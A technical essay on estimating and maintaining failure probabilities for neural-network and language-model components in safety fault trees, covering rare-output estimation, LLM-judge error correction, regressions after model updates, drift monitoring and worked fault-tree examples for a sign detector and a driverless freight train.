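$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(\mathbf{y}_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(\mathbf{y}_i)} \, h(\mathbf{y}_i)$$

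where $h(\mathbf{y}_i)$ is 1 if answer $\mathbf{y}_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model fails on 100 of 500 samples, and each failing answer is 2,000 times less probable under the original. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no failure at all in 500 answers.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, which excludes most commercial models. It can also underestimate the failure probability if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. Some of the published estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, far below anything that 10,000 samples could confirm.

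They also found that θ depends heavily on wording. They rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the model's safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the worst rewording. A precise estimate of θ for one sentence is weak evidence about users who ask for the same thing in different words, so the test prompts need to include the wordings people use.

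Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how high θ will be for the worst prompt in a large deployment, using a much smaller test. They proceed in four steps:

1. They estimate θ for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln θ), which rises as θ rises.
2. They select the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. They fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions.
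4. They extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability, which is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Researchers tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to produce a harmful output. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than of any harmful answer. The forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

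A fault tree usually needs either p, the failure probability averaged over prompts, or the probability of at least one failure in n demands. Jones and colleagues also forecast the second quantity from 1,000 test prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of 20). This error is no larger than the gap between the certificate and handbook figures for the pressure transmitter, but it is too large to show compliance with a limit. Jones and colleagues assume that deployed prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, and they warn that attackers may adapt.

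In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a model at temperature zero, so all the randomness comes from the inputs, as it does for the sign detector. They chose output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and established the true values with 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that trigger the token, did best. A method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations came second, and both beat ordinary sampling.

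These models had at most four layers, the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and the "failure" was a single token. The estimators often returned zero, and Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody has those probabilities in a real deployment.

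Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, so that a probability of one in a million might become six successive steps of one in ten. It was more accurate than the activation method on two of the three small models and nearly tied with it on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the activation method could score better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimates are usually preferable in a fault tree, but an estimator that tends to overestimate gives no confidence level and can't replace an upper limit.

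### Choosing the denominator

Published failure rates for language models often cover only some of the questions in a test. For example, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" for each model on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test in which a model may decline to answer. A rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it answered 59% wrongly and declined the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all the model's answers were wrong.

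An analyst needs both this rate and the model's accuracy to calculate the share of all questions it answers wrongly. If h is the rate and a is the accuracy, meaning the share of questions answered correctly, the model answers h(1 − a) of all questions wrongly. A rate of 59% would mean wrong answers to 12% of questions at an accuracy of 80%, and to 35% at an accuracy of 40%.

Results for Claude Fable 5.1 from September 2026 allow the full calculation. Artificial Analysis gave it an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 24% of questions wrongly and declined 9%. These results give four different rates:

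| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 24/100 | 24% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | 24/91 | 26% |
| Wrong or missing answers among all questions | 33/100 | 33% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 24/33 | 73% |

The analyst needs the first rate if the basic event is "the model gives a wrong answer", and the third if a missing answer is also dangerous. The 73% is a conditional probability, so it belongs in a tree only below an AND gate, together with the event that the model can't answer correctly. Comparing models by that rate alone can also mislead, because a model that knows more has fewer questions to guess on. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the first ranking despite a high hallucination rate.

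All four rates also depend on which questions are asked. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. A set of questions chosen for difficulty isn't an operational profile, so none of these percentages is a probability of failure on demand for a particular product.

### Errors by automatic graders

A test of the sign detector compares its output with a label. But a correct answer in free text can take many forms, so developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. The judge also makes errors, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) treats repeated scores for the same answer as noisy measurements.

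Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. The share of answers it flags is then m = sp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. Suppose a judge flags 3% of answers, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.02. The corrected failure probability is 0.011. If f is really 0.025, the corrected probability is 0.006, so a small error in f changes the result by about a factor of two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can also become unstable when engineers have few human-checked examples.

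The correction becomes impractical for rare failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one item in 1,000 is a violation and the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about half of all flags are false. At a failure probability of 0.0002, the same grader would flag about six times as many answers as actually fail. When failures are this rare, people should check every flagged answer, which is feasible because there are few.

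The analyst must also account for failures that the judge misses. If people find no real failures among the flagged answers, the zero-failure bound applies only to sp, the probability that an answer is a failure and the judge flags it. Dividing that bound by s gives the bound on p. For example, a test that supports an upper bound of 0.0002 with a perfect grader supports only 0.0004 with a judge that catches half of the failures.

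Estimating s is hard because people have to look for failures among answers that the judge accepted. In a separate audit, Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 messages from their simulated customers for invented facts, and the models flagged 1,227. Two people each reviewed 60 flagged messages; one confirmed 32 and the other 30. They found no invented facts in the 60 unflagged messages they reviewed. But if those 60 were a random sample, up to 4.9% of unflagged messages, or nearly 900, could contain invented facts at 95% confidence. That is more than the roughly 600 real cases among the flagged messages.

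Where possible, engineers should check what the model did instead of what it wrote. Li and colleagues graded the business tasks by comparing the final state of the database with the required state. In 81% of the failed runs, the model changed some record and finished normally, so a grader that checked only for those two things would have passed them.

A checker that triggers retries makes the same kinds of error. If it misses one failure in ten and never rejects a correct answer, model A's failure probability with one retry is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.0011, which is 11 times the probability with a perfect checker. Engineers shouldn't use the same judge to check answers in service and to grade the test, because the test would then miss the same failures that the checker misses in service.

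## Keeping the number valid through updates and drift

A failure probability can go out of date even if the test behind it was faultless. Under the definition that Pai and Zhao and colleagues use, the probability depends on the network's answers, the correct answers and how often each input occurs.

Replacing the model changes the network's answers. Weather, traffic or a new customer changes how often each input occurs, and a new rule or a new fact about the world changes which answers are correct.

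A change in the correct answers is the easiest kind of drift to overlook. Suppose an aviation authority decides that temporary No Entry boards, which annotators had labelled "no sign", now apply to taxiing aircraft. The images and the network's answers stay the same, but answering "no sign" for one of these boards used to be right and is now a miss.

Each change invalidates different evidence:

| What changes | Evidence that stays usable | Evidence that becomes void | Repair |
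| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Recorded inputs, their labels, the shares of each condition | Every success and failure of the old version | Run the new version on the recordings |
| The inputs | Failure rates within each tested condition | The shares, and the pooled probability | Re-weight, and test any new conditions |
| The correct answers | Recorded inputs and the network's outputs | The affected labels and all counts based on them | Relabel and recount |

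The failure rate for a condition stays usable only if that condition still contains the same kind of input. Herd and colleagues assume that it does for each combination of weather and lighting.

### Why an update breaks inputs that used to work

A negative flip is an input that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) retrained an ImageNet classifier after adding new classes. Its error on the original classes fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images were negative flips. The update must therefore have corrected about 9.4% of the images, and more than a quarter of the new model's errors were ones the old model didn't make.

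Training produces this result because it minimises the average error. All inputs share the same weights, so an adjustment that corrects some images also changes the scores of others, and training can keep a change that corrects nine images and breaks six. Adding classes makes this worse because, as Ricci and colleagues explain, it leaves less margin between the scores of the correct class and its nearest rival, so a small shift is enough to change the answer. In another ImageNet experiment, their training method, which protects the old margins, cut the newly wrong images from 9.15% to 6.09%.

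Two updates can change the average error by the same amount but break different numbers of inputs. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example with ten samples, in which one update breaks one sample and the other breaks three.

Language models can also fail on problems they solved before an update, even when their average accuracy rises. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models, mainly across five updates within one model family. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in those five updates. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. On MBPP, a larger set, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 problems,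 and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. Dividing the fewest failures by the most solved problems gives a lower bound on the regression rate of 8% for HumanEval and about 6% for MBPP.

It would help engineers to know which answers an update will break. On multiple-choice questions that the old model was known to have got right, ranking answers by the new model's confidence rated a broken answer as riskier than an intact one 82% to 85% of the time. Operators usually don't know which questions the old model got right, and without that knowledge the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. No signal worked best for every task and update.

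These models make far more errors than a safety component could be allowed to, so their regression rates don't apply to the sign detector. But even a low regression rate can multiply the failure probability of a very reliable component. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 and an update causes new failures on 1 in 5,000 demands without fixing any old ones, the failure probability triples. An update can also lower the pooled failure probability while making the network worse in snow, so engineers should compare versions separately for each condition.

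### A new version every six weeks

Suppose a system faces 500 demands a day and its developers release a new version every six weeks. Supporting a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes 29,956 failure-free demands, or about 60 days. Each version is in service for only 42 days and meets 21,000 demands, which support a claim of about 1 in 7,000 if there are no failures. The count restarts with the next version, so no version's own operation is enough to support 1 in 10,000.

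All versions together handle 182,500 demands in a year. If none fails, that supports a bound of about 1 in 61,000 on their average failure probability, weighted by use, even if the versions differ. The version now in service could be much worse than that average, and its own record still supports a bound of only 1 in 7,000 at best.

A larger fleet or less frequent releases would solve the problem. With ten times as many demands per day, the fleet would produce enough evidence to support the claim in six days. Otherwise the analyst needs to justify counting evidence from one version towards the next.

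### Giving no credit for a fix

One such rule comes from discussions about the shutdown software of a nuclear reactor. The goal was 99% confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 1,000, which requires 4,602 demands without a failure. If the software failed during the test, the developers would have to remove the fault. One proposal was to then treat the repaired software as new and repeat the test, which seems cautious because it ignores the earlier successes.

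Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that restarting the test after a fix isn't always cautious, because it ignores the failure. With enough restarts, the software will eventually pass by luck. They proposed assuming that the fix made no difference and counting every demand and failure from before and after it. One failure then raises the required total to 6,635 demands, and two raise it to 8,402.

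| Demand on which the software fails | Further demands if the fix gets no credit | Further demands if the software counts as new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,634 | 4,602 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 4,602 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,602 |

An early failure suggests poor software, so the next test has to be longer. After a late failure, the rule is more lenient than starting again, which some regulators may dislike. Littlewood and Wright prefer a version that instead sets a goal of a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands of operation. This version starts with the same 4,602 test demands but requires at least 4,627 more after any failure.

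For the system with six-week releases, the rule would let the count continue from one version to the next. The record would reach 29,956 demands on day 60, in the second version's third week. One failure would raise the total to about 47,400 demands, which would take 95 days.

All of this depends on the replacement being no worse than the original. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility of a bad fix, which could raise the failure probability by any amount. The assumption may be reasonable when a programmer corrects one faulty line, but it needs separate evidence when a neural network is retrained, because retraining changes the answers to many inputs at once.

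### Building confidence in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, replace the claim about a failure probability with the more modest claim that the system will get through a stated amount of future operation without a mishap. The assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. Each period of safe operation then justifies a further period, whose length they call the confidence horizon. They calculate this length with a worst-case prior, as in CBI.

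For a required confidence of 95%, the horizon is three times the past operation if initial confidence is 90%, but only a fifth of the past operation if it is 50%. A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. If vehicles enter service at a steady rate, a horizon of three times the past operation lasts only as long as the past operation took to accumulate.

The method fits a six-week release better than a fixed failure probability does. If a version handles its first 5,250 demands (ten and a half days) without a failure, the horizon is 15,750 demands, which is the rest of its service. The operator could then claim about a 95% chance that the version will finish its six weeks without a failure.

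The initial confidence is hard to justify, because a perception network almost certainly has faults. Bishop and colleagues allow a very small failure probability in place of zero, if it adds almost nothing to the risk over the period. For 15,750 demands, that means about 1 in 10 million. An assessor who can't be 90% sure that the failure probability is as low as 1 in 10,000 can hardly be 90% sure that it is as low as 1 in 10 million. The method is more plausible for a simple safety monitor beside the network. Even then, one mishap removes all the confidence, and the method applies only between upgrades unless the developers can show that a change doesn't reduce safety.

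### Claims that the new version is no worse

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate how much confidence an assessor can gain in a new version by showing that it is at least as safe as the old one. The assessor states a confidence φ that this is true, whatever the old version's failure probability turns out to be. As the old version's failure-free record grows, confidence in the new version approaches a limit. The formula for this limit is the same as in simple conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), with φ in place of the prior confidence.

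With φ = 0.9, a target of 1 in 100,000 and a claim of 1 in 10,000, the new version needs 8,302 failure-free demands of its own in the best case, where the old version has an extremely long record. That takes 17 days at 500 demands a day, so the claim could be valid for more than half of the new version's time in service.

Without the condition "whatever the old one's failure probability turns out to be", a clean record for the old version can eventually lower confidence in the new one. In one of the paper's examples, this happens after about 500 million failure-free demands. Even if the new version is probably no worse, the old version could be excellent and the new one poor, and a very long clean record makes that case more likely.

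Adding an independent safety monitor can justify the stronger assumption, since the combined system then fails only on demands where the old one also failed. Retraining a network doesn't guarantee this. Its developers could instead argue from past updates, if they could show that those updates were harmless. After eight updates in a row that made nothing worse, an assessor who began with a uniform prior would give the ninth a 90% chance of doing the same. But six weeks of operation isn't enough to show that an update was harmless when the failure probability is 1 in 10,000.

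The same reasoning can apply evidence gathered under one set of conditions to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which the paper uses to motivate 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.

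That seems a sensible compromise between counting all the winter evidence and discarding it, but the exchange rate holds only for the inputs used in the paper. The paper also uses the weaker form of the assumption, which omits the words "whatever the old one's failure probability turns out to be". Summer isn't safer for a vehicle whose main weakness is glare, even if it has fewer adverse situations overall. The method doesn't yet cover software updates.

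### Replaying old recordings

For a component like the sign detector, it is usually better to run the new version on recorded inputs, which remain usable after the model changes. If the operator has 30,000 representative, labelled approaches that no developer has trained on or tuned against, and the new version handles them all correctly, the operator can support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 on the day of release.

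Labelling 30,000 approaches is expensive, but engineers can run the old and new versions on all of them and label only the ones where the two disagree. The new version's failure probability can exceed the old one's by at most the share of demands that it newly gets wrong. If the versions disagree on 40 of the 30,000 approaches, and people find that the new version is right on all 40, then at 95% confidence the update has added less than 0.0001 to the failure probability. This margin accumulates with each release, so engineers have to repeat the labelled test now and then.

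Replay doesn't work as well when the component's output changes what it receives next. A language model that words a question differently will get a different reply from the customer, and the recording doesn't contain that reply.

### Noticing drift

Operators can watch for a rise in failures with a simple rule: raise an alarm whenever two failures occur within 1,000 demands of each other. If the failure probability is p and failures are independent, the average number of demands before an alarm is

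$$\frac{1}{p}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{1000}}\right)$$

The term 1/p is the average wait for the first failure, and the rest is the wait for two failures that are close enough together. At 500 demands a day, the results are:

| Actual failure probability | Average time to an alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000, as claimed | 230 days (a false alarm) |
| 2 in 10,000 | 65 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 days |

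The rule would raise a false alarm for about one in six versions that stay in service for six weeks. It detects a tenfold rise within a week on average, but detecting a doubling takes longer than a version stays in service. A wider window would detect a doubling sooner but raise more false alarms.

The rule also depends on somebody noticing every failure. If people check only a tenth of the demands and apply the rule to those, the average delay in detecting the tenfold rise grows from 5 days to 52.

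Because labeling is slow and expensive, many teams monitor the inputs instead and raise an alarm when they no longer resemble the test data. This works for changes that engineers have anticipated. If the share of snowy approaches doubles, the analyst can see it in weather records and recalculate the pooled probability.

But an input monitor can miss a serious rise in errors. To raise the failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, only nine inputs in 10,000 need to change from ones the network handles to ones it always gets wrong. At 500 demands a day, that is one such input about every two days, which a comparison of overall input distributions is unlikely to detect. The monitor may also measure the wrong features, such as brightness when the network's weakness is a new typeface on the signs. The failure probability can also change while the inputs stay the same, if the correct answers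 change or the developers replace the model. Input monitors are useful as an early warning, but the absence of an alarm isn't evidence that the failure probability has stayed the same.

### Hosted models

Many companies use a language model that runs on its provider's servers. The provider can change the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or serving software, possibly without telling customers. A customer's failure probability may then be for a model that no longer exists. Sheng and Lu measured regressions in models with public weights, because their signals need internal values that hosted models don't expose. Customers of hosted models have to look for changes without those values.

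One way for a customer to detect changes in the model is to send it the same prompts every day and compare the answers. Suppose the set has 500 prompts that the model normally answers correctly, and ordinary variation between runs makes about five answers wrong each day. If the customer raises an alarm at 15 wrong answers, and the errors are independent, a false alarm will occur about once in 12 years. An update that broke 6% of the answers, the lowest rate in the MBPP results, would add about 30 wrong answers and almost certainly trigger an alarm on the first day.

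An update that broke one answer in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of affecting none of the 500 prompts, so the test would probably miss it. A customer who can't keep the version from changing should therefore claim only what a fresh test can support. If the customer can run 500 new prompts after each suspected change and none fail, that supports a failure probability of 0.006, however good last year's record was. A contract that keeps the version fixed, or at least requires notice of changes, may be more useful than any monitor.

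### What to record beside the number

An analyst who finds the number in a report two years later needs to know whether it still applies. Salako and Muhammad, who restrict each claim to one operational slice, recommend logging each decision with the software version, the inputs and the operating conditions. For the sign detector, an entry might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
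| --- | --- |
| Event and unit | No Entry sign not confirmed, per approach |
| Claim | Below 0.0002 at 95% confidence, in the absence of attack |
| Version | Network 5.2, camera model, pre-processing 3.1, confirmation at six of 12 images |
| Profile | Shares of approaches by weather and light at airport A, from its operating records |
| Evidence | 14,978 approaches without a miss, drawn at random from that profile |
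| Dates | Recordings from March 2025 to February 2026, labelled under the sign rules of March 2026 |
| Void if | Any listed part changes; snow exceeds 3% of approaches; the sign rules change; two misses occur within 1,000 approaches |
| Expires | 1 March 2027, unless a new test renews it |

The version entry has to cover every part that affects the output, since a new camera can change the failure probability as much as new weights can. The conditions that void the claim should be specific enough to check against records. "Significant change in the environment" is too vague, because the people who want to keep using the number will decide what counts as significant. The expiry date is for changes that nobody notices, and it should come before the system enters any season or airport that the evidence doesn't cover.

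## Entering the estimate in the fault tree

An analyst can enter the network's failure probability as a single value, an upper confidence limit, a distribution or a set of conditional probabilities. The choice hardly affects the result in some trees but changes it tenfold in others.

This example uses a small fault tree built around the sign detector, with invented figures. The top event is that an aircraft taxis past a No Entry sign because the pilots miss it and get no alert, and those two events are inputs to an AND gate. The alert is missing if the hardware has failed or the network doesn't confirm the sign, so these are inputs to an OR gate below the AND gate. On a given approach at airport A, the hardware has failed with probability 0.001 and the pilots miss the sign with probability 0.0046. Engineers tested the detector on 1,000 approaches drawn at random from the airport's profile,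 and it missed nine signs. This miss rate is far higher than Pai's objective allows, but it keeps the arithmetic readable.

### A value, a limit or a distribution

The point value is 0.009. The OR gate gives 0.001 + 0.009 − 0.000009, or about 0.01, and multiplying by 0.0046 gives a top-event probability of 0.000046.

The 95% upper limit for nine failures in 1,000 is 0.016, which raises the result to 0.000078. Entering an upper limit is safe in an ordinary fault tree because the failure of a basic event never makes the top event less likely. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) relies on this property, called coherence, which a tree with a NOT gate may lack.

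If an analyst enters a separate 95% upper limit for each of ten events, the confidence that all ten limits hold at once may be as low as 50%, although the total calculated from them will usually be too high.

The analyst can show the uncertainty in the estimate by entering it as a distribution. With a uniform prior, nine failures in 1,000 give a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 992. A program draws a value from this distribution, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this thousands of times. If the other two probabilities are held fixed, the top event's probability has a mean of 0.00005 and a 90% range of about 0.00003 to 0.00008. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) explains that distributions for the basic events are enough to determine one for every event above them.

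If the same network appears twice in the tree, the program must use the same drawn value in both places. Suppose two channels run copies of a network that had no failures in 1,000 tests. Even if the copies failed independently, the mean probability that both fail would be about twice the square of one copy's mean failure probability, because a network that is worse than expected is worse in both channels.

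Some analysts use fuzzy numbers instead. A fuzzy number gives each possible value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so for "around 0.3" membership is highest at 0.3 and falls on both sides. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized*, cut each fuzzy number into intervals, one for each level of membership, and carry the intervals up the tree. Fuzzy numbers may suit an expert's rough judgement, but they seem a step backwards for a network with test results, because a membership of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any failure rate.

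### Conditions that affect both sides of an AND gate

All of these results depend on the assumption that the pilots and the network fail independently, but snow on a sign hides it from both. In this table, the network's conditional probabilities come from the earlier test by operating condition, and the pilots' are invented.

| Condition | Share of approaches | Network fails | Pilots miss the sign | Both, weighted by share |
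| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear daylight | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000009 |
| Rain | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0000003 |
| Low sun | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00008 |
| Snow on the sign | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| All approaches | 1 | 0.0090 | 0.0046 | 0.00048 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.000041. Multiplying within each condition and then adding gives 0.00048, almost 12 times as much. If $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the two failure probabilities in condition c, and a and b are their averages, then

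$$\sum_c \pi_c\, a_c\, b_c = ab + \operatorname{Cov}(a_c, b_c)$$

The covariance is positive when the same conditions make both components more likely to fail, and averaging their failure probabilities over conditions before combining them omits it. Averaging first causes no error at the OR gate here because the hardware fails equally often in all weather.

In the tree, each condition gets its own branch, with the condition as one input to an AND gate. The conditions exclude each other, so the analyst can simply add up the branches. With the hardware event included, the four choices give:

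| Entry for the network | Probability of the top event |
| --- | --- |
| Point value | 0.000046 |
| 95% upper limit | 0.000078 |
| Distribution | 0.00003 to 0.00008, mean 0.00005 |
| Separate branches by condition | 0.00049 |

The last figure is far outside the range from the distribution, which covers only sampling error in the network's average. Pai's objective also relies on the pilots, so an analyst should check how well the pilots see signs in the conditions where the detector fails.

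An analyst without conditional figures can still bound the probability of the top event. Two events can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so this probability can't exceed 0.0046, 100 times the result under independence. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) compares independence with mixed and unknown dependence in a fault tree for a pressure tank, and cites earlier work in which assuming independence made the failure probability too low.

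Conditions other than weather can also affect several sensors at once. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a radar keeps measuring distance while the sun blinds a camera, so independence is a reasonable assumption in that case. The assumption can fail when a software fault delays the data before the system combines them, or when the sensors are misaligned although each one appears healthy. Such faults need their own basic events, above the separate channels.

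### The freight train study

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) work through a complete example for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. The top event is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They adopt a limit of $10^{-7}$ such events per hour, the upper end of SIL 3. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) revise and extend the analysis.

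Each module in the system has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and signals an error if they keep disagreeing. The module's fault tree therefore has one main branch for both channels failing at once and another for one channel failing and the voter mishandling the disagreement. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that development to SIL 4 leaves no design errors in the conventional hardware and software, so the remaining basic events are hardware faults and misclassified images.

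One proposed method for estimating the network's misclassification probability sorts images into classes that the network treats alike, based on its internal calculations. Engineers then draw obstacle images at random until every known class has turned up, and repeat this many times. If no image falls outside the known classes, any undiscovered class must be rare. This method is proposed instead of counting errors because counting requires enormous samples when the probability is tiny.

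The hazard calculation, however, assumes a probability of 0.04 for each channel instead of using this method to estimate it. This value was chosen in light of published results suggesting that neither type of channel gets below 0.02. Peleska and colleagues used handwritten digits to test their technique for finding the classes, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed. Estimating a probability as large as 0.04 hardly requires a special method, since 40 misses in 1,000 independent encounters with obstacles would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.052.

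Gleirscher and colleagues then translated the module into a Markov model, which moves between states with set probabilities, and left the two misclassification probabilities as unknowns. The software returned the module's failure probability as a function of them. At 0.04 for each channel it is 0.0016, which is just 0.04 × 0.04, because sensor and voter faults add almost nothing. (For probabilities between 0.02 and 0.1 the product runs from 0.0004 to 0.01, which matches neither of the ranges that the two publications print.) They assume two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day, and multiply by that demand rate:

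| Independent modules | Probability that all fail | Hazardous failures per hour | Compared with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0016 | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1,300 times too high |
| 2 | $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | Twice too high |
| 3 | $4.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 290 times below |

Peleska and colleagues correct the figure of $6 \times 10^{-5}$ that the 2023 paper gives for one module. In the three-module design, the train brakes unless all the modules agree, so a false alarm in any of the six channels can stop it.

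The final hazard rate is $0.04^6$ times the demand rate, assuming that the six channels fail independently. The limit allows all six to miss the same obstacle about once in 830,000 obstacles. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in poor light and each channel independently misses half of those. The average miss probability could still be 0.04, but the hazard rate would be at least $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, 130 times the limit.

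Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence between the two channels of a module. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network. Passing the test is weak evidence of independence, since two channels could base their answers on different pixels and still both miss a dark object at dusk. Counting joint misses would be more direct, and is feasible for one module, where 10,000 obstacles should produce about 16. For all six channels, showing that joint misses are rare enough would require testing 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

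Fog, snow and sandstorms are shared causes of failure that the design can't remove. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise the degraded images and stop the train, and they claim independence between the channels only when no such condition is present. They also acknowledge that, under the European railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults.

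The calculation also treats each encounter with an obstacle as a single processing cycle. Peleska and colleagues' model runs ten cycles a second, so the 0.04 would have to be the probability of missing the obstacle throughout the encounter. Error rates for single images don't measure that probability. The study is a good template for the calculation, but its hazard rate shouldn't count as evidence that such a train is safe.

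### Using the tree to design the network

The train study uses its fault tree to check a design against a limit, whereas Yuhas and Easwaran use their two trees for emergency braking to choose the design. Their object detector and their monitor for unfamiliar images share one small processor, so giving one network a larger input image can make it more accurate but leave the other too little time to run.

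The paper scores each design by adding the probability of needless braking to three times the probability of failing to brake, then searches for the image sizes, thresholds and type of monitor that give the lowest score. On simulated city driving with added rain, the best detector alone scored 0.6337, and the best combination scored 0.2104 with about the same processor use. This is a relative reduction of 67%; the 42.3% reduction reported in the paper is the difference between the two scores. Adding a monitor also changed the best image size for the detector from 192 × 192 pixels to 160 × 160, so designing the networks separately would have missed the better setting. Cutting the time allowed per image from 250 milliseconds to 200 left no workable design.

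Yuhas and Easwaran assume that the two networks' answers are independent unless one misses its deadline. Their estimate is probably too high here because heavy rain affects both networks. It makes the detector miss more obstacles but also makes a working monitor more likely to trigger the brakes, so the covariance between their failures is negative. The scores are useful for comparing designs, but they aren't accident probabilities because they count single images.

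### Whether a better estimate is worth its cost

Importance measures rank basic events by their effect on the top event. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) defines the Birnbaum importance of an event e as

$$I_B(e) = \Pr(\text{top} \mid e) - \Pr(\text{top} \mid \text{not } e)$$

For independent events, this is also how much the top-event probability changes per unit change in the probability of e. Fussell–Vesely importance, which *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) describes as the most commonly used measure, is roughly the share of the top-event probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing the event. For the tree with separate branches, they are:

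| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware failure | 0.001 | 0.0041 | 0.9% |
| Network fails, clear daylight | 0.001 | 0.00085 | 0.2% |
| Network fails, rain | 0.002 | 0.00015 | 0.1% |
| Network fails, low sun | 0.05 | 0.0016 | 16% |
| Network fails, snow | 0.2 | 0.0020 | 82% |

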